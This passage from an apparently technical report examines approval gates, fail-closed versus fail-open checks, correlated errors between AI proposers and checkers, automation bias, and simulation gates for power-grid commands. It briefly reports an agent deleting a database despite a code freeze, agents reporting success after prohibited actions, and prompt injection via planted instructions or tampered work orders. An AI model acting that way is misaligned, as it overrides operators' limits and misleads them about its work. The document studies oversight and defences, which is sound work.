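The later checks were still needed after these early ones. Riegel and colleagues sorted the incidents that staff reported between September 2019 and August 2021. The daily meeting caught 61 of 83 wrong target doses and 63 of 69 cases in which the doctor had miscommunicated the treatment strategy. The final plan check caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body, but only 10 of 32 with the wrong beam settings. In a last check just before treatment, radiation therapists caught many of the errors that the physicists had missed. The numbers are small and depend on what people chose to report, but they are consistent with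 Gopan and colleagues' main point that human review misses many errors and the last check before the beam goes on still finds some.

### What an approval has to cover

Even a well-placed gate is useless if the proposer can act without it. Jason Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and Replit's agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. It's safer to give the proposer no credentials. The AI system can then write and submit commands, but only a separate program, the executor, has the key that the power grid or laboratory accepts. The executor carries out only commands that have a valid approval.

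Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that such an approval should cover one complete action with every detail filled in. A general approval to pay a supplier isn't enough, because the agent could still choose the amount and the account. One way to tie an approval to a specific action is for the checker to sign a *digest*, a short code computed from the full text of the command. The executor computes the digest again just before acting, and if even one character of the command has changed, the two codes won't match.

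In Wu and colleagues' design, each approval produces a separate grant that works only once. The grant can also expire or be revoked, and no one can reactivate it after use, expiry or revocation. This prevents an agent from making the same approved payment twice. In each of 100 trials of their reference program, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. The authors work for a security company, and the program handles only simulated money transfers, so the test shows that the rules can run as software but not that a real deployment would be secure.

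In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives a hypothetical example of why the details matter. An employee approves an agent's order for machinery after seeing the supplier, quantity and maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping address. The employee has not approved this new order, even though a face scan proved who she was. Tsipursky argues that the system should cancel the earlier approval and ask again. A person's corrections, such as the rover drivers' edits to Claude's route, should also cancel any earlier approval and require a new one.

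An approved command can also become unsafe if conditions change before it is carried out. An operator might simulate and approve a switching command at 9:00, then send it unchanged at 9:30, after another line has failed. The approval therefore has to include the system state it was based on, and the executor has to compare that with the current state before acting.

Deciding which parts of the state to record is hard. If a change in any of the Perseverance rover's several hundred thousand stored values cancelled an approval, the team would never send a plan. Someone has to list the values that matter and may leave one out.

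Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, tested a gate in a related setting, where software teams reuse old test results instead of running every test again. The gate accepts an old result only if an authorised party signed it, it is recent enough, and it applies to the exact versions of all the test's listed dependencies. They tried nine kinds of tampering or error. The gate blocked eight of them, while a gate that only verified signatures blocked three. No gate caught the ninth, which was a dependency that nobody had listed.

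They then replayed 38,083 changes from 714 public machine-learning projects. In 3.3 per cent of the changes, the rule based on listed dependencies would have reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This affected 31 per cent of the projects. They examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36.

If the list is incomplete, an expiry time limits how long an unlisted change can go unnoticed. Tsipursky suggests five minutes as an example but offers no data for it. The right length depends on how quickly the relevant state changes. Five minutes may be too long for a command to a busy power grid and far too short for a chip design whose files don't change between approval and manufacture.

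### Pauses that stop only part of a run

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and provides functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions actually stop an agent from acting. The paper states four conditions that an operator would reasonably expect to hold:

- While a request is waiting for approval, none of the run's controlled actions takes effect.
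- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, no action happens twice.
- Once the user has been told that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing further happens.

None of the six open-source frameworks that Khan tested met all the conditions. Five can ask for approval before an action, but all five had the same defect. When an agent starts two actions in parallel and one needs approval, the framework pauses that one but lets the other go ahead. Suppose an agent asks permission to cancel a customer's order and at the same time prepares an email saying the order is cancelled. The email goes out while the operator is still deciding, and it can't be recalled if the operator rejects the cancellation.

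Khan found the defect with small test programs that involved no AI model, so it exists however well a model behaves, and the model affects only how often it occurs. In tests with live models, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause, and this happened every time a model produced the parallel pattern. On a more realistic set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise, but an attacker could trigger it reliably by planting instructions in material that the agent reads.

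Other defects affected resuming, cancelling and timeouts. Some frameworks restart a step after a pause, which repeats any action it had already taken. Others report that a run has ended while one of its tools is still working, and the tool's action takes effect afterwards. One framework avoids the timeout problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the defect is avoidable. Khan leaves open whether these behaviours are bugs or deliberate design choices, though the difference probably matters little to an operator who has just rejected an action.

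Khan's repair moves the gate outside the framework. A separate program called SoundGate receives every action before it can affect anything else. While a decision is pending, SoundGate holds the run's other actions. If the operator rejects an action, SoundGate cancels it. It lets repeated actions through only once, and after a cancellation it accepts nothing more from that run. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every violation found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. It refused no legitimate changes in the customer-service tasks.

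The repair works only if every action goes through SoundGate. For network traffic, the operating system can enforce this by blocking all other routes. An agent that can write to a shared folder or talk to another program on the same machine needs further restrictions. SoundGate makes an operator's rejection effective, but it doesn't judge whether the operator's decision is right, so a bad action will still go ahead if the operator approves it. Khan found the defect, built the repair and ran the tests, so an independent replication would be valuable.

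### When the gate itself breaks

Gates are software and sometimes crash. When that happens, a fail-closed gate blocks the action, while a fail-open gate lets it through unchecked. In the example at the start of the section, letting one irreversible design through unchecked costs $10,000 on average. Holding it until the gate works again costs $1,545 plus the cost of the delay, so failing closed is cheaper if the delay costs less than $8,455. If the company can reverse a bad design for $20,000 and checks the design later, failing closed is cheaper only if the delay costs less than $135, so failing open will often be the better choice.

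Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested fail-open gates on a simulated airline service desk. The software carried out any properly written request, even one that the airline's policies prohibited. An agent could cancel a non-refundable booking without seeing an error message, and might then report that the task had succeeded. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, 78 per cent of the observed failures were silent in this way.

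The researchers added four gates, each a short program that applies one written rule. Before a change, the program reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent can try something else. The gates use no AI model, so the same call in the same state always gets the same result. For example, one gate checks a booking's fare, timing, insurance and flight status before allowing a cancellation.

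The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on tasks where a gate rejected something and by 5 points on the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers ran that test only once and the gain could be as small as 0.4 points. The gates added little benefit on a retail service desk whose software already enforced its own rules.

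Almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Only 5 per cent of another gate's rejections were correct, but a team that looked only at the overall success rate would have kept both gates.

Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open because they didn't want bugs in the gates to block good requests. If a gate crashes, their software records the error and allows the call. That is reasonable for a simulated airline, where a wrong cancellation harms nobody. But their results don't support failing open in general, because the improvement came from gates that ran properly and rejected calls.

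Crashes are also unlikely to be random. A program that reads commands is most likely to crash on an unusual one, perhaps with a missing field or an unexpected value, and the proposer may also make more mistakes on unusual cases. If 10 per cent of the designs that crash the gate are bad, instead of 1 per cent, letting a design through after a crash costs $100,000 on average. Anyone who wants to get a prohibited action through a fail-open gate also has a reason to look for inputs that crash it.

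Wu and colleagues also apply the fail-closed rule when a gate is working but lacks required evidence. Their gate doesn't approve an action if any of that evidence is missing, expired, contradictory or unknown. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's data show how much extra work this caution can create. Reusing test results according to the listed dependencies avoided 83.4 per cent of the work of rerunning everything. When they added a rule to rerun everything after any unlisted change, the saving fell to 45.3 per cent. Using software to find some of the missing dependencies kept the saving at 81.6 per cent and cut outdated reuse from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent of changes.

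A gate that fails closed, meaning it blocks everything when it crashes, is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Blocking a new chip design delays the company, but if the gate blocks the command that would relieve an overloaded power line, the line may fail while the operators restart the software. For commands like that, the operators need a second way to get a decision, such as a backup copy of the checker or a short list of emergency actions they have already checked.

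## What makes a check independent

A backup copy of a checker can keep a gate running after a crash, but it won't catch anything the original would have missed. Two different checkers can also miss some of the same errors, and so can a checker and the AI system whose work it judges.

A checker is independent of a proposer if its misses don't cluster on the proposer's errors. By this definition, a checker built at another company by people who have never met the proposer's developers may still not be independent, because it may pass most of the proposer's mistakes. *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook on AI-assisted chip design, requires at minimum that a check be able to reject a result, so restating the result doesn't count.

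### One checker, two miss rates

Suppose an AI system gets 2 per cent of its outputs wrong and a checker misses 10 per cent of those errors. Then 0.2 per cent of all outputs are wrong and pass the gate. If the checker misses 60 per cent of the errors because it shares the system's blind spots, the figure rises to 1.2 per cent. The team might not know, because the same checker could still catch 90 per cent of the errors in a test set that someone else wrote.

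Adding more checkers of the same kind makes little difference. Suppose this kind of checker never catches five-ninths of the AI system's errors and misses 10 per cent of the rest, for a total miss rate of 60 per cent (5/9 + 4/9 × 0.10). If the team runs each output through several such checkers and rejects it when any of them objects, the miss rate still cannot fall below five-ninths, or about 56 per cent.

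| Number of checkers | Bad outputs that pass if misses are independent | Bad outputs that pass with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 1.12% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 1.11% |

With the blind spot, the rate never falls below 1.11 per cent, however many checkers the team adds. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this limit more generally. In its model, each error has its own chance of getting past the checker, and the errors with a chance near 100 per cent set the limit. The paper concludes that a team must measure the miss rate on the proposer's own errors, because a checker that is excellent at catching planted errors or another model's errors can still miss the proposer's.

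Collecting enough real errors to measure a checker's miss rate takes time. With 20 errors, a team could distinguish a checker that misses 10 per cent from one that misses 60 per cent, because the first would miss about two and the second about 12. But an AI system that errs 2 per cent of the time has to produce about 1,000 outputs to make 20 errors, and someone has to find those errors without relying on the checker.

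When one cause makes the proposer and the checker fail together, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. The cause might be a shared model, training data, inputs, written specification, organisation or deadline.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, several programmers write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

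Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

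Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases. That happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. Mixing programs from the two universities wouldn't have solved the problem, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both.

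Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but can go wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Some students overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead people to the same errors. They didn't blame the specification, which had already gone through corrections after an earlier experiment. If the problem itself can lead people to the same errors, a proposer and a checker can fail together even when they share only the task.

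The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson also counted any two failures on the same input as coincident, even if the wrong outputs differed. A gate that compared the outputs would detect that difference. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

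Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

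Ron and colleagues found one fault that came from the specification, which leaves unclear how to measure a certain angle. The two natural readings give different results after rounding. A checker that interprets an ambiguous instruction the same way as the proposer will approve the output. If the specification is plainly wrong, even a perfect checker will enforce the mistake.

One remedy is to write the specification twice. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications, which software can compare automatically. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25.2 per cent of cases on one set of tasks and 10.1 per cent on another. Using two different languages reduced this to 21.9 and 5.7 per cent. The gain is modest, and using two languages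 can't fix a mistake in the original description, because both translations start from it. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about an earlier study in which one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language.

### Models that check models

When a model checks its own work, the proposer and the checker are the same model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small, publicly downloadable models answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh session, they accepted 71 per cent of the wrong ones on average. Each model also judged the other five models' wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the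 answer was its own.

A check may not be independent even if the model solves the problem again without seeing its first answer. When Jin and colleagues tried this on questions that a model had got wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79 per cent of the time. They got better results with a narrower question. The model works out which visible detail would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and a fresh session then looks for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer. However, an early version overturned 12 per cent of the correct answers that the model had accepted, so the method can also wrongly block some answers.

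Using a different model helps, but often less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

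Shared errors affect how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models are with an index that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions. They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the more accurate models were also more like the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

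Those two studies used older models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. Each model correctly picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

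Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, provide about as much as 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine models from seven families, which were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and together did no better than the best single model.

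Low correlation between judges' errors isn't enough on its own to make a panel more accurate. The errors of the frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and a panel that mixed the two groups had an effective size of 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier judges. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate. A gate could instead let any single judge block an output, but the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time and would probably block many good outputs.

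*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, found that the errors of three frontier models overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions as requirements. The low overlap suggests that the type of task strongly affects how often models share errors. Still, some overlap would occur by chance. If the percentages are the share of a pair's combined errors that both models made, two independent checkers that each err 10 per cent of the time would overlap by about 5 per cent.

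*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models improve, they become worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families. This is compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar mistakes, because a strong checker can catch more errors overall even if the few it misses are increasingly ones the proposer also makes.

A checker has to be good at finding errors as well as different from the system it checks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude had written. A fresh Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session together found 56.7 per cent of them, while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7 per cent. Much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability, since two GPT-5.4 sessions did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight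 model, was no better as a reviewer than Claude. Song worked alone, had no raw outputs for the Claude reviews and used planted errors, so the study provides little evidence about which natural errors a second model would miss.

### Shared inputs and the Therac-25

Two unrelated checkers that look at the same incomplete data will both miss whatever the data leaves out. JPL's drivers improved Claude's Mars route partly because they had ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen. If the proposer also writes the summary that the checker reads, the checker may see even less than the proposer did.

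The Therac-25 accidents show that when a single system controls a machine, checks it and reports its condition, one fault can affect all three functions. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died.

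AECL's earlier machines had *hardware interlocks*, circuits and mechanical devices that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, whatever the software did. The company left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about a hundred times as strong, with a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays.

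In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The software didn't register the change everywhere, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The operator was supposed to be a further check, but the video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. She couldn't see or hear the patient, so she depended on the machine's own sensors. The overdose had overwhelmed them, and her screen showed a dose that was far too low. She pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

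A physicist later found the same software error in an older model, the Therac-20. There the error had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers but harmed nobody, because the hardware stopped the beam. The older machine's good record had therefore made the software look safer than it was.

AECL was also a common cause of failure, because it wrote the software, chose to drop the interlocks and carried out the safety analysis. That analysis, done in 1983, left out software errors. An outside reviewer with the same documents might also have left them out, but would have had less reason to defend the omission. The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

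### People as checkers

A human approver who sees the AI's answer first can adopt its mistake, so the check may not be independent even though a person doesn't share a language model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Approvers can make both of the errors that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes, which are following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the software didn't flag it.

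*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, explains that researchers measure the first kind by looking for cases where a person switches from a correct judgment to the software's wrong answer. They don't count someone who was already wrong and agrees with wrong advice, since the advice may have changed nothing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. On easy cases where the AI was wrong, the odds of following it were about 61 per cent lower in the West Point group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The groups also differ in many ways besides military training, so the study can't show what caused the difference.

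Training seemed to help in medicine too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation in which radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias at the higher level of training were 0.09 times those at the lower level. Because the study had only 20 residents and used no real images, the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

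*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the best-known figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
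|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 54.5 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent miss rate in the opening example. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high, and radiologists in practice might learn to distrust such a product. But rarer errors might be harder to catch, since people would have less reason to look for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below its baseline.

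*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it. At a gate, a grid engineer could write down which line to switch before opening the AI's command. This takes longer than reading a proposal, and the engineer may still make the same mistake as the AI if both start from the same faulty measurement.

Explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task. When the proposer writes the explanation, it also comes from the same source as any error in the proposal. It would be safer to show the approver the original measurements or images first and make the AI's summary available afterwards.

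Approvers also need an easy way to say no. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A form that approves a plan with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it therefore makes false passes more likely. Deadlines might have a similar effect, though *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some studies and less in others.

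### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or disregard their outputs, and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, so the article may apply to some power-grid tools.

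The article's two-person rule is much narrower. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the main uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

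These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

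How much a second person helps depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms half of all false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only a quarter of them. If a strong resemblance or a high match score misleads both people, they will both confirm close to half. The Act requires separate verification, which should at least prevent the second person from just countersigning, but it doesn't require either person to judge the images before seeing the system's result.

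### When a partly dependent check is enough

A partly dependent check still catches errors. In the opening example, the checker that misses 60 per cent of errors reduces bad outputs from 2 to 1.2 per cent. With the invented costs used earlier for AI-written designs, a $500 check that finds only 40 per cent of errors lowers the average cost per design from $10,000 to $6,520. The check is worth buying, but a team that expected it to find 90 per cent of errors would have budgeted for $1,545 per design.

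The experiments with several program versions support the reply too. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. But no group failed more than 419 times, and the totals are consistent with about 18 of the programs sharing a fault that the same 419 inputs triggered. Two programs with that fault would outvote the third in their group. A gate can be stricter than a majority vote and stop whenever the versions disagree, so that a bad output passes only if all of them make the same mistake.

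*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30 per cent when all the solutions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

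Such a gain is enough if the team has measured how many errors still get through and can repair or tolerate them, but it doesn't justify treating the check as independent and removing another safeguard on that basis, as AECL did with its interlocks.

Multiplying two small failure rates is a weak basis for safety, because the result is right only if the failures are independent. Suppose an AI system sends one dangerous grid command in a thousand, and a checker misses one dangerous command in a thousand. If the two kinds of failure are independent, one command in a million is dangerous and passes. To confirm that rate directly with 95 per cent confidence, the operators would have to see about three million commands with no dangerous one getting through. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't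 establish independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. For commands like these, the operators have a better case if the second check works on a different physical principle, like the fuses in the Therac-20.

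## Testing a control command on a simulated plant before release

A command to open a power line, move a valve or change a reactor's target temperature can often wait seconds or minutes for a check, which is long enough to try it on a digital twin first, as JPL did with Claude's drive plans for a Mars rover. A power grid changes faster than Martian terrain, so its twin needs fresh measurements for every command. Machines that take new commands every few milliseconds need a faster method that filters commands while the machine runs.

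### From proposal to release

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate of this kind for AI agents that operate power grids. It handles each command in five steps:

1. The AI proposes one *typed action*, a command from a short fixed list. It can change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the demand at one location or do nothing. The AI has no credentials for the grid's control system.
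2. A monitor checks the form of the command: whether the line or generator exists, whether the numbers are in the allowed range and whether any field is missing.
3. The monitor copies the grid's current state, applies the command to the copy and calculates how much power each line would then carry.
4. It compares this predicted state with fixed limits. The grid must stay connected, no line may exceed its rating, generators must stay within their range, and cuts in demand must stay within a budget.
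5. If the predicted state meets every limit, the monitor releases the command. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the limits that the command would break, and passes the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

The gate releases action *a* in state *x* only if *a* is well formed and the model's predicted next state, *f*(*x*, *a*), is in *S*, the set of states that meet all the limits.

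Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, are each rated at 100 MW and carry 70 MW. An AI proposes opening line A, perhaps following a tampered work order. The command is well formed, so it passes the second step. But the model predicts that A's power would shift to B, raising its load to 140 MW. The gate rejects the command because that is 40 MW over B's rating.

The operators could first reduce the total flow to 90 MW. Opening A would then put 90 MW on B, and the gate would allow it. TwinGridShield checks one action at a time, so it needs new measurements between the two steps. If it used the planned 90 MW and the reduction had failed, it would release a command that puts 140 MW on B.

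### A perfect score and what it measured

Rafy tested the gate on a small standard grid with 14 connection points and 20 branches. A random program proposed one action in each of 1,000 trials, and no language model took part. In the 500 trials that represented an attack, the program was set to pick a dangerous action 84 per cent of the time and did so 421 times. In the other 500, it was set to do so 6 per cent of the time.

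| Check | Dangerous actions released in the attack trials | Safe actions blocked in the ordinary trials | Time within which 95% of checks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 421 of 421 | 0% | 0.31 ms |
| Form of the command only | 421 of 421 | 0% | 0.48 ms |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 of 421 | 0% | 0.41 ms |
| TwinGridShield | 0 of 421 | 0% | 0.44 ms |

The text filter checked the material given to the AI for signs of an attack, but it missed instructions that were disguised or hidden in a retrieved procedure. TwinGridShield checks only the command's predicted effect, so it doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the AI.

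The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the same model, measurements and limits determined both which actions counted as dangerous and which ones the gate would block, so only a software bug could have produced a false pass or a false block. Rafy acknowledges this and relies mainly on a second experiment, in which the gate kept its original model while the "real" grid differed from it.

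| Size of the error | Dangerous actions released when load measurements were wrong | Dangerous actions released when real line ratings were lower than the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Measurement errors did less damage than rating errors because some measurements were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. In the two-line example, if B can really carry only 80 MW, the gate will still approve the command that puts 90 MW on it.

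The gate blocked no safe actions in this experiment either. The rating errors couldn't have made it do so, because any flow above the model's limit was also above the lower real one. Operators could allow for such errors by setting the gate's limit at 80 per cent of each rating, but the gate would then block a command to put 90 MW on a line whose true limit is 100 MW. Rafy mentions this trade-off but doesn't measure how many good commands a safety margin would block.

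The paper also proves a guarantee. No released command can break a limit, provided that every command goes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model predicts the relevant parts of the next state exactly. The last condition is the hard one, and it can fail in several ways:

- The model may leave out part of the physics. TwinGridShield uses *DC power flow*, a simplified calculation that ignores voltage limits. It also predicts the flows after the grid has settled, so it can't show a dangerous swing on the way there.
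- The measurements may be wrong or old.
- The map of the grid may be out of date. Suppose the twin still shows a third identical line that is actually out for repair. It would predict that opening A leaves 70 MW on each of two lines, when B would really carry all 140.
- A limit may be missing. If engineers have temporarily lowered B's rating and nobody has told the gate, it will enforce the old number.

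The guarantee also covers only one command at a time, so an attacker might cause harm through a series of commands that each pass.

### Rules and simulations

A gate can check a command against written rules, simulate its effects or do both. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for process plants where an AI proposes how to recover from a fault. It reports no performance figures, so the comparison rests on engineering reasoning.

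| | Rule-based check | Simulation-based check |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether the equipment exists, the next operating mode is reachable and the valves and pumps suit that mode | How the plant would behave over time after the command |
| What it catches | Invented equipment, forbidden routes, mismatched valves | Targets the plant can't reach, slow recovery, equipment at its limit |
| What it misses | Anything that depends on how the plant changes over time | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
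| Cost and speed | Nearly free, so the AI can try many times | Slower and more expensive, so only a few tries are practical |

Their two example plants show when each check is suitable. The first is a mixing unit with three tanks that empty through a main pump or a bypass pump. If the main pump fails, the AI should switch to the bypass. If only a sensor has failed, the main route still works and switching would be an overreaction. Rules can capture these choices because the unit has few modes and valves.

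The second plant is a stirred reactor whose chemical reaction gives off heat. Deposits gradually make cooling less effective, until the cooling valve is fully open. An AI might then request a lower temperature. That temperature is within the permitted range, so a rule would allow it, but the reactor can't reach it. A simulation would show the temperature staying too high. The AI could then propose reducing the flow into the reactor so that the reaction produces less heat.

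Simulation time depends on the model. TwinGridShield's simplified calculation for 14 connection points takes less than a millisecond. In the RestoreBench experiments described below, a tool that tries up to 12 commands with a fuller calculation takes about half a minute. A sensible gate would run the quick rule checks first and simulate only the commands that pass.

When a command fails a check in Vyas and colleagues' design, the AI receives the reason and tries again. They recommend telling the AI which limit the command broke, by how much, and what equipment was involved, because it will find an acceptable command faster than if it is told only that the command failed. After a fixed number of attempts, an ordinary safety procedure takes over.

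Retries also give bad commands more chances to pass the check. Suppose the AI has misunderstood the fault and all its proposals are bad, and the check misses 5 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad command passes in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A low limit on retries is therefore useful even when each check takes almost no time or computing power.

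### Language models with and without a solver

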